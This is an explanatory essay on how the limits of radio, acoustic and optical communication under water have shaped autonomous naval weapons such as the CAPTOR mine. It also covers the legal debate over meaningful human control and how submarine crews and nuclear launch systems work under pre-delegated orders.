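# How the limits of underwater communication shaped autonomous weapons and the rules for controlling them

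## Human control of a weapon that cannot be contacted

The Mark 60 CAPTOR (short for "encapsulated torpedo") was the US Navy's standard deep-water anti-submarine mine during the Cold War. Aircraft or submarines laid it, an anchor held it to the ocean floor, and its sonar detected passing vessels. According to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, it had enough computing power to distinguish submarines from surface ships by their sound, and it released its torpedo only against submerged targets.

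Suppose a crew laid one of these mines in March and a submarine passed it in August. Nobody involved in laying the mine would know the submarine was there. The mine's electronics would compare the submarine's sound with stored signatures, the sound patterns that identify types of vessel, and release the torpedo if they found a match. The signatures would not have changed since March, because the Navy never updated them once a mine was in the water. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, makes this point and adds that no human was "in the loop" at the moment of attack.

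The Navy has since retired CAPTOR. Its successor, Hammerhead, will carry the Mark 54 torpedo, according to Janes' *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system* reports that the Navy has ordered 188 more Hammerheads in a contract change worth $229.7 million, with the work due to finish by October 2028. The magazine lists communications among Hammerhead's improvements on CAPTOR, but the new mine still has to work where communication is poor.

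Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and sound carries little data and carries it slowly, so navies have spent more than a century releasing weapons under water that they could not call back. These weapons lacked what the field calls a link, which is any channel through which a person can send orders to a weapon or receive information from it after release. Diplomats and lawyers now argue about how much control people must keep over weapons that find their own targets. Undersea weapons provide the longest record of people trying to keep some control without a link.

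### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense, in its policy Directive 3000.09, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both use almost this definition. The US definitions depend mainly on what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A Cold War mine can therefore qualify, while a modern drone with complex software does not if a pilot on the ground picks each target.

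Governments disagree about which tasks a weapon must perform alone to count as autonomous. A group of government experts has spent years drafting a description of such weapons under a UN weapons convention. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has them "identify, select, and engage" a target; the experts had dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. Because the verbs are joined by "and", a weapon must perform every task alone to meet the definition, so each added verb gives a government another place to insert a nominal human and declare the weapon outside it. A U.S. Senate bill instead uses "identify, select, or engage", so one task is enough. The bill also refers to a weapon acting without "intervention by or communication with" an operator, which makes the lack of communication part of the definition.

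The harder dispute is over what it means to select a target. The Navy may have selected CAPTOR's target when it chose submerged submarines with certain signatures, or the selection may have happened in August, when one particular submarine matched. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds no authoritative answer. If selection includes choosing the category of target, people do part of it and no weapon selects entirely alone. If it covers only finding the individual vessel, the machine does all of it, but only because the definition leaves out the human part. The experts' draft avoids this problem by specifying that a weapon still fits the description when a human operator has set the target's parameters, so CAPTOR is an autonomous weapon under that wording.

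No treaty yet settles how humans must control such weapons. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

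### What counts as meaningful control

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must keep enough influence over each use of force to be responsible for it. Almost everyone accepts some version of the principle, but there is almost no agreement on the phrase. Alternatives include "appropriate levels of human judgement", "sufficient level of human involvement" and, in the experts' draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

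*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, examined what these phrases have in common. It found that those who use them agree that people must control weapons in specific attacks, but disagree about how and when. Under the study's own test, a weapon's user must be reasonably certain what the weapon will do in the place where it will operate, and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in the specific attack.

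Critics find "meaningful human control" too vague to apply. Sari reports in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that delegations repeatedly made this complaint about the UN draft. Sari himself thinks the phrase identifies the problem but does not specify what compliance requires, and that a careless definition would be worse than none.

Much of the argument about a weapon without a link is over whether a person can finish judging an attack at the moment of releasing the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the attack starts at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger. They took the phrase about direct danger from a 1982 survey of military lawyers about mines. The ICRC still takes this view of when an attack starts in 2026. According to Sari, this view requires users to satisfy themselves, at activation,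 that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation.

Sari thinks a crew cannot fully verify a mine's target before releasing it. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and he divides that duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that this object is the one about to be struck. A crew laying a mine can decide in advance that enemy submarines are lawful targets, but it cannot confirm anything about a submarine that will not arrive for five months. Part of the duty must therefore be met after release, and Sari sees three ways to do this: the weapon can refer the decision to a person, verify the target itself, or hold fire when it cannot. A mine without a communication link cannot refer the decision to a person, so it must verify the target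 with its own sensors or hold fire.

The disagreement matters less for a submarine than for a lorry, which may carry troops one day and flour the next. A naval vessel is a military object by nature, and Boulanin and colleagues use it as an example of a target that a user might reasonably judge in advance, provided its nature does not change while the weapon is operating. A submarine remains a submarine, but it may belong to a neutral navy, or the war may have ended since the mine was laid, and a stored signature contains no information about a ceasefire. The case for judging everything at release is therefore strongest under water, but even there it weakens with every month the mine stays live.

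### When a person can intervene

There are four times at which people can exercise control over a weapon: during design and testing, at the decision to release it, in the period after release, and at recovery. (The UN experts used a longer list in 2018, with separate entries for early study, development and purchase.)

During design, engineers choose the sensors, decide how closely a detected object must match a target, and rule out whole classes of target, as CAPTOR's designers did with surface ships. Testing shows how often the resulting identifications are wrong. Because all of this happens long before anyone knows which war the weapon will be used in, Boulanin and colleagues do not accept control at this stage as a substitute for control at the point of use.

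A commander who knows the state of the war decides whether to release the weapons, and chooses where, when and how many. The commander also sets whatever the designers have left adjustable. These restrictions, fixed before release, are called pre-set limits and cover area, depth, running time, target type and arming period.

After a weapon is released, a person needs a communication link to watch what it detects, correct its target signatures, veto an attack or switch it off. The law of war expects an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. An officer who has laid a mine may learn this about its target but have no way to act on it, short of sending a ship to the spot. UNIDIR considers the combination of changing circumstances and lack of communication especially troubling, since political aims can shift, or a conflict can end,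 while a weapon lies in wait.

Recovery means finding the weapon at the end of its active life, making it safe, and learning what it did. Lack of contact only partly hinders this. A crew with a good chart can go back and lift a moored mine, and a self-neutralisation device can make a mine or torpedo harmless after a set time or event without receiving a message. But the crew gets no signal from the weapon showing whether it is still live, has drifted, or has already fired.

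Losing the communication link does not affect human control over the weapon's design, testing or release. It removes control between release and recovery, the only stage at which the actual target is present, and weakens control over recovery. Boulanin and colleagues describe the effect as distance in time, space and understanding between the decision to use force and its consequences. They say the delay could last from hours to months.

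### Which kinds of control need a link

The experts at the 2019 workshop behind the SIPRI and ICRC study disagreed about what limits autonomy. Some held that technology is the only limit, so a sufficiently capable weapon would need little human control during an attack. Others held that the law requires human judgement however capable the machine becomes. Both groups accepted the same practical measures, which Boulanin and colleagues sorted by what they act on: the weapon, its surroundings, or the interaction between weapon and user.

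Limits on the weapon restrict the types of target, the area and duration of operation, and the size of the effect. They also include fail-safes, which shut the weapon down if it strays or malfunctions. Nearly all of these limits work without a communication link, because people build them in or set them before release. Remote deactivation is the exception. The UN experts' draft calls for people to be able to deactivate a weapon in good time "and/or" for the weapon to include some means of self-destruction or self-neutralisation. Only the second option is available for a mine out of reach.

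Limits on the surroundings keep the wrong people and objects away from the weapon. A navy can lay its mines where civilians do not go, or it can declare an exclusion zone and warn shipping to stay out. This also works without contact with the mine, since the warning goes to the ships. But the user has to find out by other means, such as patrols, whether the zone is still empty. On land, armies marked and fenced their minefields, but those measures failed to protect civilians, and in 1997 states banned anti-personnel mines by treaty. Far fewer people pass through deep water, although UNIDIR warns against assuming that the sea is uncluttered, since the stretches worth mining tend to be crowded or contested.

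The remaining kind of control is human supervision, which means watching the weapon and being able to intervene. Both require a communication link, so without one the only part of this control left is the training that users receive beforehand.

Boulanin and colleagues expected most situations to need all three kinds of control together. They wrote that where one is weak, the others may have to be stronger, and that weapons aimed at objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances. Their account of current practice is less convincing. They state that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision, yet in the same passage they count landmines among the oldest autonomous weapons and call supervision of them impossible. The claim does not fit a moored mine such as CAPTOR either. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026)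 describes existing systems more carefully, as working "often under human supervision" and generally where civilians are absent.

### Three reasons for silence

A weapon may be out of contact for three reasons, and more than one can apply at once. The link may be physically impossible because no usable signal can cross the water between the weapon and its user at that depth and distance. An enemy may be jamming the link, which means drowning out or disrupting a signal that would otherwise get through. Or the user may avoid the link, since a transmission can give away a position and an open channel gives an opponent something to disrupt or take over. UNIDIR distinguishes impossible communication from undesirable communication. The jamming category comes from the SIPRI and ICRC study, which advises users in contested areas to plan for losing supervision altogether.

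### Two questions about the undersea record

Weapons also became autonomous where communication links were good. The Phalanx gun, which finds and shoots down incoming missiles, entered service on US warships in 1980 with its crew only a few decks away. The usual reason for automating such a defence is that people react too slowly. UNIDIR lists further motives for autonomy at sea, including the cost of keeping crews there and the hardship of long submarine missions. It is therefore unclear whether the lack of a link caused weapon autonomy under water or only removed an objection to something navies wanted for other reasons.

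In place of live supervision, somebody had to choose the weapon's settings, its location, its time limit and the warning to shipping. Each choice had to remain suitable for as long as the weapon stayed dangerous.

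## Why radio, sound and light carry so little under water

A shore station can send a short coded message to a submarine a hundred metres down, and two machines a few metres apart can exchange video by light. But no wireless link yet carries live video horizontally through several kilometres of seawater, which is roughly what an officer would need to watch a distant weapon select its target.

### Radio in a conductor

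Radio waves travel easily through air because air contains almost no free electric charge. Seawater is full of charged particles from dissolved salt, and a radio wave's electric field moves them, creating an electric current. The current heats the water very slightly, drawing energy from the wave. Each metre of water absorbs the same fraction of the signal's remaining strength, so the signal fades exponentially.

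Physicists express the rate of fading as a skin depth, the distance over which the wave's amplitude falls to about 37% of its starting value:

δ = √(2 / ωμσ)

Here ω is 2π times the frequency in hertz, μ is the magnetic permeability of water (practically the same as that of empty space, 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre), and σ is the conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre for seawater. The skin depth is about 29 m at 76 Hz and 1.8 m at 20,000 Hz. Skin depth is inversely proportional to the square root of frequency, so reaching 16 times deeper requires a frequency 263 times lower.

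Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a tenfold drop in power. A signal loses 8.7 dB over each skin depth. A 76 Hz signal therefore loses about 30 dB by 100 m, which leaves a thousandth of the power that entered the water, enough for a good receiver. A 20,000 Hz signal loses 49 dB in the first 10 m and would lose almost 490 dB by 100 m, more than any transmitter could make up for.

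Ordinary radio penetrates far less. Durham University's *Answer to Electromagnetism Example Question 11* (2021) applies the formula at 3 MHz, a shortwave frequency, with a slightly higher conductivity. The skin depth is 13 cm, so the amplitude falls by a factor of 4.8 million in the first two metres. A Wi-Fi signal disappears within about 10 cm, according to Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs*.

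### Broadcasting to submarines

Low-frequency radio waves get through water, but they are hard to produce. To radiate efficiently, an antenna typically needs to be about a quarter of a wavelength long. At 20,000 Hz the wavelength is 15 km, so a quarter-wave antenna would be nearly 4 km long.

Navies still build the huge antennas needed to reach submarines by radio. The Harold E. Holt station in Western Australia transmits to submarines at very low frequency (VLF), the band from 3,000 to 30,000 Hz. Its thirteen towers, the tallest 387 m high, support a network of wires covering more than 400 hectares. Contractors are now overhauling the station, and a naval officer involved said, "It's a Cold War artefact but physics don't change" (Australian Department of Defence, 2025). An aircraft can do the same job by trailing a wire antenna. *Here's How The E-4B Nightwatch Talks To Submarines* (Cenciotti,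 2026) describes the 15,000-foot (4.6 km) wire that the American E-4B command aircraft would use to pass the President's orders to missile submarines. The US Navy is also renewing the VLF transmitters on its E-6B relay aircraft, according to *RTX to upgrade high-power transmitter aboard E-6B airborne command post* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026).

Sources differ on how deep these broadcasts reach. Furgolle (2026), in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, gives a few tens of metres for VLF. The U.S. Navy's *Extremely Low Frequency Transmitter Site* (2001) gives tens of feet at about 20,000 Hz. Both are consistent with the formula, since a signal at the bottom of the band, 3,000 Hz, has a skin depth of 4.6 m. But the smaller figure is more realistic, because nearly all the American stations listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Very Low Frequency (VLF)*, which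 describes the system in the 1990s, transmitted between 21,000 and 25,000 Hz.

To reach submarines at their working depth, the US Navy transmitted at 76 Hz, in what it calls the extremely low frequency (ELF) band. The wavelength at that frequency is almost 4,000 km, and nobody can build an antenna a quarter of that length. The Navy instead chose sites in Wisconsin and Michigan where the bedrock conducts electricity poorly, so current fed into the ground at one end of an overhead line travelled hundreds of metres down before returning at the other end. This made the antenna effectively much larger than the line. Even so, the Wisconsin site needed more than 28 miles of line, and the two sites together radiated only eight watts.

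Those eight watts covered most of the world's oceans. The wave travels between the ground and the ionosphere, the layer of charged particles in the upper atmosphere. *ELF Propagation Update* (Bannister, 1984) puts the loss at only 1 or 2 dB per thousand kilometres. The Navy considered the system practically impossible to jam, but closed the transmitters in 2004, citing improvements in VLF. Russia and India have also built ELF stations.

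Low frequencies carry little data. Shannon's formula, C = B log₂(1 + S/N), gives a channel's maximum data rate C in bits per second, where B is the bandwidth (the width of the band of frequencies in use) and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A transmitter at 76 Hz has at most a few tens of hertz of bandwidth, and its signal arrives faint against radio noise from lightning around the world. The VLF stations have more bandwidth, and each could send up to four channels of 50 bits per second.

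Data rates at ELF are much lower. In December 1972 two engineers boarded the submarine USS Tinosa with an experimental receiver. While the boat was submerged in the North Atlantic, a test transmitter in Wisconsin radiating less than a watt sent it the twenty-character motto of the US Naval Academy. Lincoln Laboratory's *Extremely Low-Frequency Communications* gives the rate as 0.03 bits per second. At five bits a character, the motto would have taken about 55 minutes. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Communicating with SSBNs* (2006), the physicist Nicholas Christofilos had expected six words a minute from the original proposal, which was for a far bigger installation. One early design had more than 100 buried transmitter bunkers and an antenna under 3,000 square miles of land.

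Communication is also one-way, because a submarine can receive these signals on an antenna it trails through the water but lacks the power and space to transmit them. For the 76 Hz system, the antenna is several hundred yards long, according to the Association of Old Crows' *The Bat, the Whale, and the Secretive ELF*. Furgolle considers such antennas incompatible with small underwater vehicles. A weapon that did carry a receiver could be ordered to stop but would have no way to confirm that it had received the order.

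Two newer techniques aim to extend the range of radio under water. The company Saltenna excites waves that cling to a boundary, such as the one between water and seabed or water and air, and so avoid some of the loss in open water. In three field trials, these waves carried signals many times further than the usual models predict, according to Marine Technology News' *Saltenna Demonstrates Cable-Free Radio Links for Subsea Communication in Recent Paper* (2026). *Magnetoelectric antenna aims to boost underwater comms 800 billionfold* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes a low-power antenna for underwater robots, built at the University of Florida, that has a range of up to 730 m. That range would help robots working in a group but is too short for a navy to reach a weapon tens of kilometres away.

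### Why sound is slow and narrow

Sound travels as a compression of the water, so the conductivity of salt water does not weaken it as it does radio. Because water is hard to compress, sound moves through it at about 1,500 m/s, over four times its speed in air but still 200,000 times slower than radio. Sound is nevertheless the only established wireless method beyond about 100 m, according to *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024). Most underwater machines that communicate use an acoustic modem, which sends digital data through water as sound.

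Water absorbs high-frequency sound much faster than low-frequency sound. By a standard approximation, the loss is about 0.07 dB per kilometre at 1,000 Hz, a little over 1 dB at 10,000 Hz and 34 dB at 100,000 Hz. Over 50 km, a 100,000 Hz signal would lose 1,700 dB. A long-range modem therefore has to use low frequencies, where little bandwidth is available. By Shannon's formula, the narrow bandwidth limits the data rate, so longer range means lower speed. Hydro International puts the usable bandwidth over tens of kilometres at only a few thousand hertz and the typical rate at a few hundred bits per second.

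Echoes also corrupt sound signals. Sound reaches the receiver both directly and by reflecting off the surface and seabed, so late copies overlap with whatever the sender transmitted next. *E2E-WAVE* (2026), a project to send video by sound, used recordings from real seas with echoes spread over 100 to 130 milliseconds. If a modem sent 5,000 symbols a second, each symbol's echoes would overlap with at least the next 500 symbols. The resulting errors badly disrupt ordinary compressed video, since a single corrupted byte can make the decoder lose synchronization and drop whole frames.

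Movement shifts the frequency of a sound signal. A vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s, a thousandth of the speed of sound in water, shifts a 13,000 Hz signal by 13 Hz. The same movement would shift a radio signal by five parts in a billion. An acoustic receiver has to track this shift continually while the echoes also change and the noise varies from place to place and from hour to hour.

Sound also bends towards water in which it moves more slowly, so differences in temperature and salt can steer it away from some places and leave shadow zones where a receiver picks up nothing. This bending can also help, because sound collects in the layer where it moves most slowly and carries further there. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes a trial off La Spezia, Italy, in November 2025 in which vehicles started at random depths, measured the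 speed of sound as they moved, and settled where it was lowest. A weapon could use this method only if it could also do its job at the best depth for listening.

### What acoustic modems have achieved

The longest link in this literature crossed 3,250 km of the North Pacific, from southern California to Hawaii, in a trial reported in 2001. The sound would have taken 36 minutes to arrive. *Mean-Field-Type Game Theory with Rosenblatt Noise* (2025) reports that the link carried 37.5 bits per second and that the receiver had to combine the signals from 20 hydrophones, or underwater microphones. Li and Zheng's *Experimental Evaluation of JANUS Fast Modes in Very High Acoustic Frequency Bands* cites a rate of 200 bits per second over 33 km, using frequencies of 300 to 400 Hz.

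Modems in recent field trials work over shorter distances and are not much faster. The ones in *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026), tested in lakes and coastal waters, deliver 1,000 bits per second and hold a stable link out to 5.5 km. Those in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) reach 100 bits per second and need about five seconds between transmissions. *A Survey on Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2017) lists a modem from 1984 that sent 1,200 bits per second over 3 km of shallow water. The comparison is rough, because the newer figures may include overheads that the older one leaves out, but forty years of much better electronics have not improved underwater modems as much as they improved radio.

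Better signal processing can get more data through. A sender with several transducers can aim its signal to suit the echoes, but it first has to learn about them from a test signal, and sound is so slow that the echoes change while that signal crosses a few kilometres. In *Transmit Beamforming for High-Rate Underwater Acoustic Communications*, Cuji, Singer and Stojanovic (2026) therefore used only the angle of the main path, which changes slowly. On sea recordings from 2010, with the information three seconds out of date, their method delivered about 4,900 bits per second with no bit errors, while an older method that relied on the full pattern of echoes did much worse. The transmitter in those recordings was 3 to 7 km away, according to the *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026). The test reprocessed old data and used a twelve-element array, so a small weapon with one transducer is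 unlikely to do as well.

Data rates are much higher over shorter or vertical paths. The 2017 survey lists 120,000 bits per second over 620 m of deep water. Cuji and colleagues also cite a 2021 Japanese system that sent data straight up from a seabed lander at the equivalent of 60,000 bits per second over 10 km. A vertical path has far fewer echoes, but it requires a receiver almost directly overhead.

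JANUS, the first digital standard for underwater communication, was designed for compatibility rather than speed. All NATO members have recognised it since March 2017. Modems from different manufacturers previously could not communicate with one another. JANUS gives them a common way to make contact, after which they can switch to a faster method if both have one. It uses 13 pairs of tones between 9,440 and 13,600 Hz. In each pair, one tone stands for 0 and the other for 1. The sender hops from pair to pair so that an echo of the last tone falls on a frequency the receiver is no longer monitoring.

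A basic JANUS packet holds 64 bits, some of which identify the type of user and check for errors. The sender adds redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors, which turns the 64 bits into 144 tones, and puts 32 known tones in front for synchronisation. Each tone lasts about 6.3 milliseconds, so the packet takes 1.1 seconds to send. The standard's information rate is 80 bits per second. Li and Zheng tested a fast version in two lakes and on an ocean coast and reached up to 34,500 bits per second, with about one bit in a thousand wrong. They achieved this by using higher frequencies, between 96,000 and 134,000 Hz, where absorption limits the signal to short distances.

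### Light

Light is also an electromagnetic wave, but water is fairly transparent to a narrow band of it, the blue and green that divers see at depth. An optical modem flashes a lamp or laser in that band millions of times a second. According to Marine Technology News (2026), the Swiss firm Hydromea says its LUMA modem can send up to 10 million bits per second, about a thousand times the data rate of sound.

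Water absorbs light and particles scatter it, so the light weakens exponentially with distance and optical links work only over metres or tens of metres. Their performance also varies from day to day, because plankton can shorten the range and sunlight can swamp the receiver near the surface. *Underwater communication without data cables* (Fertigungstechnik, 2025) reports that engineers testing an optical link off Numazu, Japan, in August 2025 recorded the turbidity, chlorophyll and stray daylight along with the transmission speed at each distance.

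The beam fades so quickly that an enemy has trouble intercepting it, so Hydromea advertises the modem for covert use. But the other end of the link has to be within a few metres of the weapon. The modem therefore suits a vehicle that returns to a dock to unload its data, but is of little use for a weapon already on its way to a target.

### Reaching the surface

The simplest solution is to put an antenna above the water. A submarine near the surface can use satellites at high data rates, but, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Extremely Low Frequency Communications Program* explains, it has to move slowly and stay shallow, and both make it easier to find. John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, made the same argument to Congress in 1984 when he defended the 76 Hz system. An uncrewed vehicle that surfaces at agreed times runs a similar risk.

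A submarine can stay lower and send up a mast, a towed antenna or a buoy on a cable. Furgolle thinks none of these suits a small vehicle particularly well. (A cable laid all the way back to the user avoids the problem entirely, and some torpedoes trail one.)

A gateway buoy has a radio above the water and an acoustic modem below, and passes messages between them. Schneider, Goetz and Nissen used one in an international sea trial with an acoustic network of 11 nodes and found that it improved the network's performance, since a message that crosses most of the distance by radio spends much less time in the water. Schneider and Goetz later measured the range of such buoys with high-frequency radio and with LTE, the technology used by 4G phones.

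Relays can also sit under the water and pass a message from one to the next, which Fraunhofer FKIE's *Data Transmission and Communication Beneath the Water's Surface* calls "multi-hopping". Ten hops of 5 km allow a faster modem than one hop of 50 km. The sound's travel time is no shorter, though, because the total distance is the same, and each relay adds a delay because it must receive the packet before sending it on. Someone has to lay the relays beforehand, so they suit home waters better than an enemy's.

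Every relay near the weapon can help an enemy locate it. A buoy is visible, drifts, and makes noise when it passes a message down. An enemy who can jam the buoy's radio can also cut off everything below it, and the navy then loses contact with its weapon, as a drone operator does when the drone is jammed.

### An image and an order to abort

Suppose a weapon is 50 km from the officer responsible for it and the two communicate by sound. Each message between them takes 33 seconds to arrive. A signal in the JANUS band would lose more than 70 dB to absorption alone over that distance, so the modem would have to use lower frequencies. A rate of 80 bits per second is still a fair assumption, given the 200 bits per second achieved at 33 km.

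The weapon detects a ship and sends a 100-kilobyte picture of it. At 80 bits per second, the picture's 800,000 bits take 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, to send. By then, a ship moving at 20 knots would be about 100 km from where the weapon detected it. An order to abort fits in a single 64-bit packet and arrives 34 seconds after the officer sends it.

| Link | Order to abort, 64 bits | Image from the weapon, 100 kilobytes |
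|---|---|---|
| 76 Hz radio at 0.03 bits per second, as in 1972 | 36 minutes | No way to send it |
| One VLF channel at 50 bits per second | 1.3 seconds | No way to send it |
| Sound over 50 km at 80 bits per second | 34 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Sound over 5.5 km at 1,000 bits per second | 4 seconds | 16 minutes |
| Light over a few metres at 10 million bits per second | Immediate | 0.08 seconds |

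(The 16 minutes allow for splitting the image into 500 packets, the largest that the 5.5 km modem accepts, with a short preamble before each.)

A real abort order would be somewhat longer because it would need an authentication code. Without one, an enemy could forge the order and switch off every weapon in the area. A 128-bit code would add 1.6 seconds at 80 bits per second, which is small compared with the signal's 33-second travel time.

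An order to start is just as short. Laursen (2026), in *Comms and Control*, describes seabed nodes, built by the British firms ecoSUB and Sonardyne, that lie dormant until an acoustic signal wakes them and then launch a small underwater vehicle. The node then sends the vehicle position updates at ranges of up to 600 m. The vehicles are civilian-style survey craft, but the same method would work equally well for sending commands to a mine.

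### Which kinds of control remain

An operator kilometres away cannot steer a weapon by live pictures over any wireless link that stays under water, except perhaps from a ship directly above the weapon. Hydro International compares the task to driving a rover on Mars, where the delay alone would prevent live steering even with enough bandwidth.

An officer could veto an attack over an acoustic link, but the exchange would be slow, and the officer would have to judge the weapon's classification of the target without seeing the evidence for it. The link can carry that classification and the weapon's position and condition, but not the sonar image. The weapon could report "submarine, bearing 040" in one packet and have an answer in a little over a minute. Sari's first option for checking a target after release, that the weapon refer the decision to a person, is therefore open at this range,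 provided the attack can wait that long. But if the sensors had mistaken a neutral submarine for a hostile one, the officer could not tell from the message.

Recalling a weapon requires the least communication, because a one-way message of a few dozen bits is enough. The weapon doesn't reveal its position by listening, but the sender may reveal its own, because a sound loud enough to carry 50 km also reaches every enemy hydrophone within that distance. A navy can shift that risk to a fixed transmitter or a buoy, but it cannot guarantee that the order arrives, since the weapon may be in a shadow zone or too deep to receive the broadcast. An officer would need a reply to confirm that the weapon had received the order, and an acoustic reply would reveal the weapon's position to anyone listening.

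## Submarine crews acting without orders

Navies first dealt with the limits of underwater communication by leaving decisions to people. A submarine captain sailed with written authority to attack and written limits on it, and once the boat dived, nobody ashore could change either until it came up to listen. In this arrangement, called pre-delegation, a superior authorizes the use of force in advance and a subordinate later uses it without a new order. A captain's orders restrict the place, time and target of an attack, as a mine's settings do, but a captain, unlike a mine, can notice that the orders no longer fit the situation.

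### What a captain took to sea

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea*, by Dubivko, the captain of one of them, B-36, describes his orders. Headquarters gave him several sealed envelopes. He could open the one containing his route only after clearing the bay, and the others only on a signal from Moscow. His chart marked points he had to pass at set times, and he had to report in code from some of them. Headquarters later stopped the boats short of Cuba and assigned each a waiting area off the Bahamas.

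Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, sailed aboard another of the boats, B-59, and quoted the main rule of engagement in a talk in Moscow in 1997. According to Arkhipov, in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a captain could use conventional weapons on an order from the navy's commander-in-chief or "in case of an armed attack at the submarine". The second condition required no message, so a captain out of contact had to decide for himself what counted as an armed attack. Arkhipov thought that cannon fire from an aircraft passing close to the boat could be interpreted as an attack or not.

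The captains also had scheduled listening periods, when they brought their boats near the surface to receive messages. Dubivko felt he could not miss one, because he expected the signal to start fighting at any hour and wanted to be able to shoot first. But each session brought the boat closer to the aircraft hunting it, and radio contact was poor even near the surface. When B-36 ran out of battery power and had to surface among American ships, its crew sent Moscow the news 48 times before anyone replied.

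### Why each boat had its own area

A submerged crew that hears another submarine cannot see it, and calling to ask whose it is would give away the crew's own position. Headquarters therefore assigns each submarine its own area and keeps other friendly submarines out of it, a practice now called waterspace management. A captain can treat any other submarine inside his area as foreign, but has to assume that one outside it might be friendly. The boats do not need to communicate with each other, but the system works only while each is where headquarters believes it to be.

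A captain acting without orders can make a bad decision because his information is wrong, as happened on B-36. Headquarters kept telling its captain, Dubivko, that another boat of the brigade, B-130, had a position next to his. In fact B-130 was far away with broken diesel engines. One night Dubivko's sonar operator heard two sources of noise, one of them an American ship, and Dubivko concluded that the other was B-130 trying to escape. He let the Americans track him for several hours to draw them off. By the time he tried to get away, two more ships had arrived, and B-36 eventually had to surface.

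The mistake gave away Dubivko's position, but nobody died. If a captain had made the opposite mistake and believed there were no friendly submarines nearby when there was one, he could have torpedoed it. Dubivko later left his assigned area without permission because an American helicopter carrier had taken up position in the middle of it. That was probably sensible, but it meant that headquarters could no longer be sure which waters to keep other submarines out of.

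### How a launch order reaches a missile submarine

Submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles have much better communication links than B-36 had. Holland (1988), a retired American rear admiral, called it a "false assertion" that nobody can talk to a submarine. American boats on alert receive message traffic continuously, according to the Naval Submarine League, and an agency outside the Navy checks how well they received it on each patrol.

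Britain keeps one missile submarine on patrol at all times. The submarine transmits only if it can no longer do its job. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, explains that the launch system therefore cannot depend on a reply from the crew. Gower commanded two submarines and was later the senior Ministry of Defence policy officer for nuclear command and communications.

Only the Prime Minister can order a British launch, but he or she may name deputies to take over if the Prime Minister is killed. The armed forces advise on whether an option is feasible but have no formal part in the choice. Each set of targets has its own designators, which the submarine's weapon system recognises. The firing message consists mainly of these designators and a launch time. The Prime Minister authenticates the message from a secure site, normally a bunker beneath the Ministry of Defence in London. Two authorised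 people then handle it at every stage, and transmitters send it by several routes.

On board, two officers other than the captain check that the message is genuine and decode it, using two separate sets of cryptographic material that match the sets in London. The captain takes the boat to a launch position and must turn his own key to permit firing.

Gower reports that no test firing message has failed to reach the submarine in more than fifty years. The test records are secret, and because the tests took place in peacetime, they cannot show how the system would perform after a nuclear attack on Britain.

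Nobody can redirect or destroy a missile after launch. The Prime Minister also cannot count on cancelling an order once it is sent, because the cancellation might not reach the submarine in time. Officials would therefore advise a Prime Minister who had any doubt to delay the order until the last safe moment.

### What the crew can do alone

Britain and the United States use the same missile, the Trident II D5, but have different safeguards against a crew launching it without orders. Many nuclear weapons have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon unusable until somebody enters a code. For decades neither navy put such locks on its submarine missiles. American crews relied on procedure. Different people held the several keys, and most of the crew took part in a launch, so enough sailors acting together could have fired without an order.

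In 1992 a US commission on nuclear fail-safes recommended a control device that would work only with a message from outside the submarine. The Navy had it fully in place by 1 October 1997, and since then American crews have been unable to launch their nuclear missiles without such a message.

In 2019 British submarines still had no lock that needed a code from outside the submarine, and Gower infers that each carries everything it needs to launch against a wide range of adversaries. This is deliberate, because a missile that needed a code from London would be useless if an attack destroyed the government and its transmitters, and an enemy might be tempted to try such an attack. The American lock protects better against a rogue crew, but it makes retaliation depend on at least one transmitter surviving.

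Each new British Prime Minister writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine in case the state is destroyed. The four letters are identical and handwritten, and each is kept in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News. A captain may open the letter only after a long series of checks to confirm that the state has been destroyed. The government formally acknowledged the system in 2008. Gower dates last-resort arrangements to the first British missile submarines in the late 1960s, but Robert Forsyth, who was second-in-command of one before leaving the Navy in 1981, recalls that the letters were introduced later.

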